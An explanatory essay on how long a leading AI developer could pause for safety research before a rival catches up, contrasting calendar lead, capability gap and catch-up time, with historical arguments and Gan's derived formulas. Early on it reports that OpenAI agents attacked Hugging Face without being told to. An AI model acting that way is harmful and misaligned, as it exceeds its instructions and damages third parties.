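# How long an AI leader can pause: catch-up time versus the capability gap

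## Three ways to measure a lead

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the world's most capable AI systems. Usually one of them has the strongest models, and the others trail it by some months. American developers are also ahead of Chinese ones, by a margin that people also tend to give in months. The *leader* is the company or country with the most capable AI, and the *follower* is its nearest rival.

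During 2026, the heads of several of these companies and more than a thousand of their employees argued that the world may need a way to slow AI development so that safety work can keep up. A leader that stops while its follower carries on will eventually lose its place. The word "lead" can refer to three quantities that are relevant to how long this takes. They are equal as long as research runs at a steady pace, but they can differ by a factor of four or more once AI systems speed up AI research.

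### Why a leader might stop

Safety research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, testing whether they do, and containing the damage when they don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two reasons why this work needs more time. First, AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause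 its own model training.

Amodei concedes that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models were too weak to show the failures that safety researchers worry about. Current models show plenty of them, and Amodei thinks a leader who spent an extra year or two working on such models could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts the same idea into a mathematical model. Gan separates the danger of using an AI model of a given capability, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause removes the danger of training for as long as it lasts. The danger of use remains, but safety knowledge keeps accumulating, and that knowledge lowers both dangers at every later level of capability. With Gan's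 illustrative numbers, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at each later level to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. The case for stopping depends heavily on this figure, which nobody has measured.

Rivals limit how long an AI leader can pause. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter saying that society may need "the option to buy time" but that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up.

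One way around this is to treat a lead as a budget of time. In an earlier interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei supposed that the United States was two years ahead of China and suggested that it could spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete halt both infeasible and undesirable. A halt is still the simplest case to reason about, since a leader that only slows to below its follower's speed uses up the same budget more gradually.

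### How AI speeds up AI research

AI improves for two broad reasons, as the research organisation Forethought explains in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Developers use more computing power (*compute*), and researchers improve the software, which includes the model's design, the training method, the data and the tools around the finished system. Until recently, people did all of the software work. AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and they have begun to propose experiments too. In this *AI-accelerated research*, each better model speeds up the research that produces its successor.

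Several things slow the loop. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more effort. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Speeding up one step also tends to shift the delay to another. After Claude began to write most of Anthropic's code, for example, Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck. Forethought compared past rates of software progress with the growth in research effort behind them and concluded that the loop could plausibly overcome diminishing returns even with no new chips.

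Forecasters mark the stages of this process with milestones. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines an *Automated Coder* as an AI that can do all of an AI project's coding and so replace its coding staff. People may still be better at what the group calls research taste, which is the ability to choose research directions and experiments and to learn from the results. A later milestone, *Top-expert-dominating AI*, is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

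The time between the two milestones is the *takeoff period*. In a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, it lasts a year and a half if nobody slows down, though the group is highly uncertain about the speed. The group would most like to slow down late in this period, when going too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. Research would also be fastest then, so the measures of a lead would differ most when a leader most needed to know which one to use.

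### Calendar lead, capability gap, catch-up time

The *calendar lead* is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. If the follower's best model in December matches the one the leader had in June, the calendar lead is six months. It is sometimes called the raw lead, or the lag. Most statements that Chinese models are some number of months behind refer to this measure. It is the easiest of the three to observe because it requires only two dates.

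The *capability gap* is how far the leader is ahead of the follower at one moment on some scale of capability. It has no natural unit, so one can measure it in benchmark points or in months of progress at some reference speed.

In Gan's model, the same lead in time can correspond to very different capability gaps. The model's capability index runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and the full-speed takeoff period lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates, so the leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the index and only 3 for the second. A follower three months behind at the end is therefore half the index behind. By the same equations, the leader covers about 4 percent of the index in the first three months of the takeoff period, so a three-month lead at that stage is a small capability gap. The exact proportions depend on Gan's assumptions, but any strong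 acceleration would give the same pattern.

*Catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped advancing now. Past dates alone cannot determine it, because it is a forecast of what would result from a decision the leader has not made. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer make this complaint, arguing that the important thing for anyone planning a slowdown is what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down.

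The *usable safety margin* is the part of the catch-up time that a leader can use for a pause. A leader that used all of the catch-up time would restart level with its rival. It has to hold some back to notice if the follower is closer than expected, to get its own research going again, and to keep whatever lead it still wants at the end. In Amodei's example for ChinaTalk, the margin was six months out of two years.

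### Two years or six months?

Suppose the leader and follower have been improving at the same steady speed, with the leader six months ahead. AI assistance then makes the leader's research four times as fast. After a while the leader is again six months ahead by the calendar, but it has worked at the new speed for all six of those months and made as much progress as used to take two years.

The factor of four is a round number chosen for illustration. It happens to match the median answer when Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff in March 2026 how much AI had multiplied their output. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and higher output per person doesn't necessarily speed up progress by the same factor.

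| | Steady research | Leader's research four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar lead | 6 months | 6 months |
| Capability gap, in months of progress at the old pace | 6 | 24 |
| Catch-up time if the follower works at the old pace | 6 months | 24 months |
| Catch-up time if the follower gets the same AI assistance | 6 months | 6 months |

According to the *old-pace intuition*, a leader that halts now has two years before the follower catches up, because the follower must still make two years' worth of progress and works at the speed it always did. On this view, acceleration has helped the cautious leader by turning its six-month lead into a two-year one.

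On the *same-assistance intuition*, the follower needs only six months to catch up. Its models today are as good as the leader's were six months ago, so they should speed up its research as much as the leader's models sped up the leader's. As its models improve, its research should keep accelerating as the leader's did, so it repeats the leader's last six months of progress in about six months. This holds even if the capability gap is enormous, because the follower would close it correspondingly fast.

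The disagreement is about where the speed-up comes from. If it comes with a level of capability, anyone who reaches that level has it, and the same-assistance intuition is right. If it comes from things only the leader has, such as enough chips to run thousands of AI researchers, a follower with equally good models may still progress slowly. Gan's model includes both effects. Research productivity depends on the capability of a developer's AI models, by the same rule for leader and follower, while research capacity depends on each developer's own compute. A follower with good models and few chips would take between six months and two years to catch up.

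Both intuitions ignore what the follower learns from the leader. Gan splits a follower's progress into *own research* and *diffusion*. Own research is what the follower would achieve with its own people, chips and models if it learned nothing from the leader. Diffusion is what it gets from the leader through publication, imitation, staff who change employers, theft, and *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

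Diffusion can make the catch-up time longer or shorter than the calendar lead. A follower that has kept pace mostly by copying will slow down as it nears a leader that has stopped, because less is left to copy. For this reason, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted, although it puts the American calendar lead at about 4 to 8 months. Gan's formula for catch-up time rests on the same reasoning. Theft can shorten the catch-up time. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a rival who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could erase much or all of a lead overnight. The leader would then have little or no time to pause, whatever its calendar lead or capability gap.

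### Companies and countries

A leader may be a company with domestic rivals or a country with a foreign one, and the time it can pause may differ between the two cases. Companies in one country buy similar chips and hire from the same pool of researchers, so the follower resembles the leader and the same-assistance intuition is more plausible. The difference in resources is larger between the United States and China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China overall. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models.

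In Gan's calibration, a follower that is six months behind, has little research capacity of its own and relies heavily on diffusion needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. A follower equally far behind but with as much compute as the leader needs 4.4 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader. It needs less than six months because compute keeps growing, so the follower has more now than the leader had at the same level. Both figures follow from assumed inputs.

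A single company can pause whenever it likes, but Anthropic expects this would do little beyond changing who is in front. A government that made all its domestic developers stop together, as the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States, would have to worry only about being caught by the foreign follower. The same six months of calendar lead could then allow the country to pause for a year, compared with less than five months for a company acting alone.

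## Arguments from history: does a lead grow or shrink when progress speeds up?

The example of the six-month lead assumed that the leader is still six months ahead after its research accelerates. But the lead could grow if the leader pulls away, or shrink if everyone speeds up together. Nobody has yet seen AI go from human level to far beyond it, so people arguing about this have relied heavily on older technologies such as warships, atomic bombs and the machines of the Industrial Revolution.

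### Bostrom's cyclists

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter, Bostrom thought this would happen if the gap in capability between the first project and the rest became big enough. A faster takeoff (the climb from human-level AI to AI far beyond it) would widen the gap.

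If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. For the middle case, Bostrom imagines a one-year takeoff with a follower six months behind. In the first nine months, the AI reaches the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it, and in the last three it reaches strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while the follower doesn't reach the nine-month point until month 15. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap between them widens once the first goes over the top and starts downhill.

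The calendar lead in this example stays at six months, and according to the same-assistance intuition, so does the catch-up time. But Bostrom wanted to know whether the leader could use those months to disable its competitors, not whether it could pause.

He also considered how copying affects a lead. Followers who can imitate the leader gain on it, but a follower that falls too far behind may no longer be able to understand or use what the leader has found.

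Grace's summary includes a contrary view from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He argued that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, so the world overtakes the group unless it shares or sells its technology. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

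### Kokotajlo's thirty years

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project could gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In such a *soft takeoff*, progress is continuous and many projects share in it.

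The argument starts from the claim that a 30-year lead could be decisive in the industrial era. Kokotajlo borrows chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 percent of the time. He claims that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. By 1860, for example, a single iron-hulled steamship could have beaten the best fleets of 1850 combined. Kokotajlo says he is no historian but feels fairly confident about this.

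He then scales down the 30 years to account for faster progress. At 10 times the pace, the world makes 30 years' worth of progress in 3 years, and at 100 times the pace, in 0.3 years, or just under four months. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years should then be decisive too.

Kokotajlo uses a simple model to explain how a project could get that far ahead. Each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them or keep them private. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most private discoveries has the most in total. He therefore answers Christiano that the leader can make far fewer discoveries than everyone else combined and still be ahead, because it also has everything they publish. If having more discoveries also speeds up research, the lead grows even faster.

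The last step is that a project could keep its secrets for long enough. Leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which Kokotajlo didn't expect to speed up nearly as much as AI research. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. England failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but it had to guard an entire economy for decades, while an AI company would have to guard one organisation for a few years. Investors, a parent company or a government could fund the company in the meantime, so it wouldn't need to sell products that rivals could copy.

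Kokotajlo estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage, whether or not it chose to use it. His numbers are loose. In his illustrative scenario, the leader's advantage narrows from a year to six months, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and 5 years is well short of the 30 on which his argument depends.

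### Two cars and a wind

Kokotajlo promised an improved version of the post but never wrote it, because while preparing it he found what he called "a big mistake". In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that he had confused two measures of a lead in his argument about DSA (decisive strategic advantage). One is the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. The other is clock time, which he defines as how long the follower will take to have as many ideas as the leader has now. If everyone makes discoveries ten times as fast, the leader needs ten times as many private ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

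The number of ideas is a measure of the capability gap, and Kokotajlo's clock time roughly corresponds to catch-up time. He was writing about who could dominate the world, but the same mistake would mislead a leader planning a pause.

Kokotajlo illustrates the difference with two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car always passes each point three seconds after the first. This represents projects that keep all their ideas to themselves, and it matches the same-assistance intuition. He thought it more realistic that the leader finds perhaps 10 percent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries, which act like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

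Suppose the follower starts 100 ideas behind. In the first year, the rest of the world publishes 90 new ideas, which both projects can use. The leader finds 10 more and keeps them private, and the follower finds 9. Everyone's pace then doubles each year. For comparison, suppose instead that both projects rely entirely on their own ideas. Each still doubles its pace every year, and the follower repeats the leader's progress a year later.

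| Start of year | Follower's new ideas per year (approx.) | Gap in ideas, with wind | Time to close it, with wind | Gap in ideas, no wind | Time to close it, no wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 12 months | 100 | 12 months |
| 2 | 200 | 101 | 6 months | 200 | 12 months |
| 3 | 400 | 103 | 3 months | 400 | 12 months |
| 4 | 800 | 107 | 1.6 months | 800 | 12 months |
| 5 | 1,600 | 115 | 0.9 months | 1,600 | 12 months |

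When progress speeds up, the leader is 15 percent further ahead in ideas after four years, but the follower could close the gap in under a month. The leader goes from finding 10 private ideas a year to finding 80 by the fourth year, but the follower finds nearly as many. The gap is about 100 ideas, and the follower could close it faster and faster because public ideas arrive at a growing rate.

The result depends on how much of the progress the leader makes itself and how much of that the follower can match. Suppose instead that 30 of the leader's first 100 new ideas are its own, and that the follower adds only 10 of its own to the 70 public ones. After four years of doubling, the gap in ideas has quadrupled to 400, and the follower needs just under four months to close it. The catch-up time has still shrunk from a little over a year, but much less sharply.

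Kokotajlo made a similar exception. He thought a single corporation doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Otherwise, he thought, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the 20th century. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and objected only to the idea that a company could. Under the wind model, one reason to treat countries and companies differently is that a large country produces more of the world's ideas than any one company and depends less on what outsiders publish.

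### Would the lead really collapse?

One reader of the review asked whether the power to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and that his model was "a bit janky" on this point. If dominance does depend on ideas, a leader could become more dominant while losing most of the time it has available for a pause. A company with 115 private ideas and a follower less than a month behind might win a conflict fought today, but it couldn't pause for a six-month safety project.

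Another reader pointed out that later ideas may be harder to find than early ones. Kokotajlo agreed but hadn't modelled this, and he didn't think it contradicted his argument. In the table, the number of new ideas per year would double more slowly, or stop doubling, so the catch-up time would fall more gradually. With no wind, the lead in time wouldn't necessarily change, because the follower would meet the same difficulties a year after the leader. The same reader expected progress to come in bursts, as developers open up one line of research after another. Different developers could then lead in different areas, although Kokotajlo suspected that the bursts might average out.

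A third reply was that if technology speeds up while spying and leaking stay at roughly their old pace, a leader can build up more secret ideas before any leak out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the wind. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* predicts that leaks will fall sharply once AI systems replace human researchers, because no people will know the secrets. A rival could still learn by using the leader's products or make the same discoveries independently.

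That comment appears under Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, which argues that if economic growth keeps getting faster, an initial economic lead keeps growing. People often draw AI progress in a similar way, as two copies of one steepening curve, with the follower's copy shifted to the right by some number of months. The vertical distance between the curves then becomes enormous, but whoever draws the chart has already fixed the horizontal distance, which is the calendar lead.

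Critics of such charts object that they assume a constant lead without arguing for it. Whatever keeps one country a year ahead now would have to keep it a year ahead when each year brings ten times as much progress. Better AI could also make it easier to steal model weights, code and training data. The charts are right for developers who have equal resources and learn nothing from each other or anyone else, but few real rivals fit that description.

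### What past races can show

Some evidence suggests that leads in time have shrunk as technology has sped up. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long 46 major product innovations were on sale before competitors began to enter the market. The average fell from almost 33 years at the start of the 20th century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986. The wind model predicts a change in this direction. However, the figures cover only when rivals began to compete, and a new entrant's product may be much worse than the original.

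Military technology gives some evidence the other way. Gilli and Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), compare Imperial Germany, which built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, with present-day China, which has struggled to match American stealth fighters. They argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation is now harder, despite globalisation and better communications. A follower may know what the leader has built but lack the industry and experience to build it.

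Bostrom collected the lags between the United States and the Soviet Union in six Cold War technologies. They were about 49 months for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellite launch, 4 for the intercontinental missile, 1 for human spaceflight and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The last race had the longest lag, so there is no sign of a steady decline. The list is of little use for predicting any particular AI lead, because the lags ranged from one month to five years between the same two rivals. Past races are more useful for showing which conditions matter, especially how much knowledge is public and how hard it is to turn that knowledge into a working product.

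No leader in these races stopped to let the follower catch up. The United States kept building weapons after its first atomic bomb and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet lag of 49 months tells us how long a halt in 1945 could have lasted only if the Soviet programme would have gone just as fast without continued American work to learn from and to fear. The same problem applies to the help a follower gets from public ideas. That help continues through a halt if the ideas come from the rest of the world, but it shrinks if many of them come from the leader.

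Bostrom did consider a leader that pauses, but he relied on argument instead of historical evidence. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he supposes that making an AI system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is finished. In a tight race, a team that did this work might lose its lead to a less careful one. He argues that publishing code and research makes races tighter, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in their computing power and data. The lead a team would need to pause for six months and stay ahead depends on how fast its rival could move without it.

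## Deriving the catch-up time after a halt

Gan derives two formulas for the catch-up time, one for a follower that relies only on its own research and one for a follower that also learns from the leader. Both assume that the leader completely stops improving its models while the follower carries on as before.

The derived catch-up time ranges from less than the calendar lead to three times that lead or more, depending on the follower's resources and how much it has been copying.

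### A follower that learns nothing from the leader

Gan treats the speed of AI progress as a product:

speed of progress = research productivity × research capacity

Research productivity, φ(F), rises with F, the capability of the developer's current models, because better models do more of the research. Research capacity grows with the square root of the compute the developer puts into research, so four times the compute gives only twice the capacity. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so capacity doubles every twelve. The growth rate of capacity, γ, is then ln 2 / 12, or about 5.8 percent a month.

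To catch up, the follower has to cover the ground between its own level and the leader's. Some of that ground is easier than the rest, because research is more productive with better models. Dividing each small step in capability by the productivity at that level gives the amount of research the step requires. Adding up the steps from the follower's level to the leader's gives the total:

W = ∫ dF / φ(F)

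The leader has already done this research. It did so during the L months before it halted, where L is the calendar lead. If the leader's capacity at the halt is 1, its capacity s months earlier was e^(−γs). Over those L months, it therefore did this much research:

W = (1 − e^(−γL)) / γ

The follower now has to do the same amount, because it passes through the same levels of capability and has the same productivity at each. Its capacity at the halt is κ, measured as a fraction of the leader's, and grows at the same rate γ. In the T months after the halt, it does this much research:

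κ (e^(γT) − 1) / γ

Setting the two amounts equal and solving for T gives the catch-up time:

T = (1/γ) ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) / κ]

The capability gap and φ have dropped out of the formula, leaving only the calendar lead, the follower's relative capacity and the growth rate of capacity. The catch-up time is the same whether better models speed up research twofold or a thousandfold between the two levels, because the follower will get the same help from them that the leader had.

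This is the same-assistance intuition with two corrections. A follower with less capacity than the leader takes longer to make the same progress. But the follower also makes that progress later than the leader did, when everyone has more compute, which shortens the catch-up time. If the two have equal capacity and it isn't growing, the catch-up time is exactly the calendar lead.

Over Gan's 18-month takeoff period, the size of the capability gap has little effect on the catch-up time. Suppose the follower is three months behind and has as much research capacity as the leader. If the leader halts in month 3, it has reached about 0.04 on the capability index and the follower is at 0. If it halts in month 18, it has reached 1 and the follower is at about 0.49, a gap twelve times as wide. The follower needs about 2.6 months to catch up in both cases.

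Research near the end of the takeoff period is up to ten times as productive as at the start, so crossing the wider gap takes only about 2.4 times as much research as crossing the narrow one. By month 18, the follower also has 2.4 times the research capacity it had in month 3, so both gaps take it the same time to cross.

### Fewer chips, more time

If the lead is six months, a follower with the same capacity as the leader needs 4.4 months to catch up. A follower with 0.71 of the leader's capacity, which corresponds to half the leader's compute, needs 6.0 months. The leader had that much compute six months earlier, so this follower retraces the leader's last six months at the same speed.

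The same formula gives the catch-up times for other leads and other amounts of compute:

| Follower's research compute, relative to the leader's | Relative capacity, κ | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 2.6 months | 4.4 months | 7.0 months |
| One half | 0.71 | 3.5 months | 6.0 months | 9.3 months |
| One quarter | 0.5 | 4.8 months | 8.0 months | 12.0 months |
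| One sixteenth | 0.25 | 8.5 months | 13.4 months | 19.0 months |

Doubling the lead less than doubles the catch-up time, and if the follower has the same capacity as the leader, the catch-up time has an upper limit. Suppose capacity has always doubled every year and continues to do so. The leader could then do at least as much research in the next twelve months as it has done in its entire history. A follower with the same capacity could therefore redo all of that research within a year, however long the lead.

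An advantage in compute can make up for a shorter lead. To have about seven months before a follower catches up, the leader needs to be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, or 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter.

The formula also applies to the earlier example, in which the leader's research runs four times as fast as it used to and the follower is six months behind. If the speed-up came from better models, a follower with equal, steady capacity needs six months to catch up. If it came from resources that only the leader has, the follower has a quarter of the leader's research capacity and needs 24 months if that capacity stays steady, or 13.4 months with Gan's growth in compute. The old-pace intuition is therefore right only if the leader's advantage is in resources and the follower's resources don't grow while it catches up.

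Research can also accelerate because it becomes easier for everyone over time, whatever models they have. The wind in Kokotajlo's model, a growing stream of public ideas, is an example. In Gan's formula, such a trend works like faster growth in capacity, so it raises γ. If γ were twice as high, an equally equipped follower six months behind would need 3.5 months to catch up instead of 4.4. A stronger wind therefore shortens the catch-up time, whereas better models leave it unchanged when both sides get them at the same level of capability.

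### A follower that also copies

Most followers do learn from the leader, and this changes the answer. Gan assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month. Call the gap G, the monthly share δ, and the speed of the follower's own research a. For a simple derivation, Gan holds a constant, which leaves out the acceleration for now. The follower's speed is then:

a + δG

Once the leader has halted, the gap shrinks at this speed, so dG/dt = −a − δG. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, then t months later it is:

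G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The number u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If u is 4, the follower was getting four fifths of its progress from the leader and one fifth from its own work.

To compare the catch-up time with the calendar lead, Gan supposes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both developers were then moving at speed a + δG₀, so the leader was at the follower's current level G₀ / (a + δG₀) months ago. Dividing the catch-up time by this lead gives:

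T* / L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

When there is hardly any diffusion, the ratio is close to 1, so the follower takes about as long as the calendar lead to catch up. The ratio rises as diffusion becomes more important, and it has no upper limit. For u = 4, it is 5 × ln 5 / 4, or about 2.01. A leader with a six-month lead could then pause for about twelve months before the follower catches up.

Suppose the gap is 6 units when the leader halts, and the follower has been advancing 1 unit a month until then, with 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion.

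| Months after the halt | Remaining gap | Speed from own research | Speed from diffusion | Total speed per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. By the end, it has almost nothing left to copy, so it progresses at a fifth of its speed before the halt. Catching up would have taken six months if the follower had been making all its progress through its own research, and thirty if it had lost all access to the leader's work when the halt began.

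Among followers that were equally fast before the halt, those that copied most give the leader the most time, because their own research is weakest and they slow down most once the leader stops. For any particular follower, however, more diffusion always means catching up sooner.

### How much copying does a one-year catch-up require?

Gan takes both the American lead of 4 to 8 months and China's one-year catch-up time from the AI Futures Project. The ratio formula shows how much the follower must have been relying on diffusion for both figures to be right.

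| Calendar lead | Catch-up time ÷ lead | Diffusion ÷ own research, u | Share of follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

None of this confirms the one-year estimate, which is an input to Gan's model. The AI Futures Project attributed the estimate to Chinese copying but didn't publish a calculation. Changing the estimate changes the implied share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. With a six-month lead, that share would be 58 percent for a catch-up time of nine months and 94 percent for eighteen months.

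An independent measurement of the diffusion share would test this derivation. If the share were 50 percent, for example, a leader with a six-month lead would have only about 8.3 months after halting before others caught up.

In Gan's full model, the follower's own research speeds up as its models improve and its compute grows, while diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap. When the model is fitted to a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start. Lengthening the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months barely changes that starting share, which rises to 82 percent.

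An awkward implication of the fit is that, at the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research would run at only 0.13 times the leader's speed. In Gan's model, a developer could reach that speed with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute.

Gan also tried followers with stronger research of their own. The followers in the next table are all six months behind and were moving at the same speed before the halt, but they differ in how much of that speed came from diffusion.

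| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |

Parrack's estimates of Chinese compute point to the lower half of this table. If a leading American company does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart, the Chinese company's relative speed is about 0.53 and its catch-up time is 6.0 to 7.6 months. Even comparing the two countries as wholes, with a ninefold difference in compute, gives a relative speed of about 0.33 and a catch-up time of 7.6 to 9.1 months.

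A full year is hard to reconcile with these figures if the lead is six months. It could be right if Chinese developers get much less out of their chips than American ones do, or if diffusion fades faster than Gan assumes. A leader that plans for twelve months is relying on at least one of these conditions.

Acceleration doesn't support the longer estimate of the catch-up time. When the leader in Gan's full model develops at full speed, the gap on the capability index widens many times over during the takeoff period, but the catch-up time falls from 12.0 months to as little as 9.9. The catch-up time is longer than the calendar lead because the follower has weak resources and loses the benefit of diffusion as it closes in.

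### Slowing the follower down

A leader could also try to lengthen the catch-up time directly. Restrictions on chip exports would mostly reduce the follower's own research, while better security against theft and copying would reduce diffusion. Gan uses the model with constant research speed to calculate how much time a small cut in either would add.

A small percentage cut in the follower's own research adds that percentage of the calendar lead to the catch-up time. A small cut in diffusion adds the same percentage of the difference between the catch-up time and the calendar lead. If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, the difference is also six months, so a 10 percent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

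Which cut delays the follower more depends on the size of the lead. If the catch-up time is still twelve months but the lead is only four, the follower depends heavily on copying. A 10 percent cut in diffusion then adds about 0.8 months to the catch-up time, and the same cut in the follower's own research adds 0.4. With an eight-month lead, the two figures swap. Knowing how much a rival copies would therefore help a government decide whether to focus on chips or on security.

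Gan also tested larger cuts in the full model, where research accelerates:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months |
| Own research speed cut by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 14.9 months |

These interventions aren't equally hard to carry out, and Gan doesn't model their costs, so the table doesn't show which is most cost-effective. Halving the growth of research capacity adds relatively little because the follower keeps all the capacity it has on day one, and the difference takes months to build up.

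Halving the diffusion rate adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, less than the simple formula gives. With the numbers from the month-by-month example, that formula gives a catch-up time of 16.5 months at the halved rate. The increase is smaller in the full model because the follower's own research speeds up during the wait and makes up for some of what it can no longer copy.

All these cuts take effect when the leader halts, and the gap at that point is the same in each case. A cut made a year or two earlier would also slow the follower before the halt, which would widen the gap. If the leader starts protecting its work only when it halts, the follower may already have taken much of what it needs.

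### Does diffusion close a fixed share of the gap?

The twelve-month figure depends on how quickly diffusion fades. Gan assumes that diffusion closes the same share of the gap every month. This resembles Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps's 1966 theory of economic growth, in which a country becomes more productive partly through its own discoveries and partly by adopting technology from the leading country. The further behind the country is, the more it gains by adoption.

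Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this theory with a *logistic* version, which multiplies the diffusion term by the ratio of the follower's productivity to the leader's. This makes little difference when the follower is close to the leader, but diffusion becomes much weaker when the follower is far behind, perhaps because the most advanced technology is hard for a country that far behind to use.

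Data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favoured the logistic version. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that in 1960 a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling for its productivity to grow faster than that of the United States. They found 27 countries below this threshold, and 22 of them did fall further behind over the next 35 years.

If AI diffusion works in the same way, a halt gives the leader less time. Copying is then hardest when the gap is wide, so as the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy but can use what remains more easily. The earlier follower is six months behind and gets 80 percent of its progress from diffusion. If it is at half the leader's level when the leader stops, it catches up in about 9.7 months under the logistic law, instead of 12.1. For a follower even further behind, the monthly gain from diffusion would at first rise as the gap narrowed.

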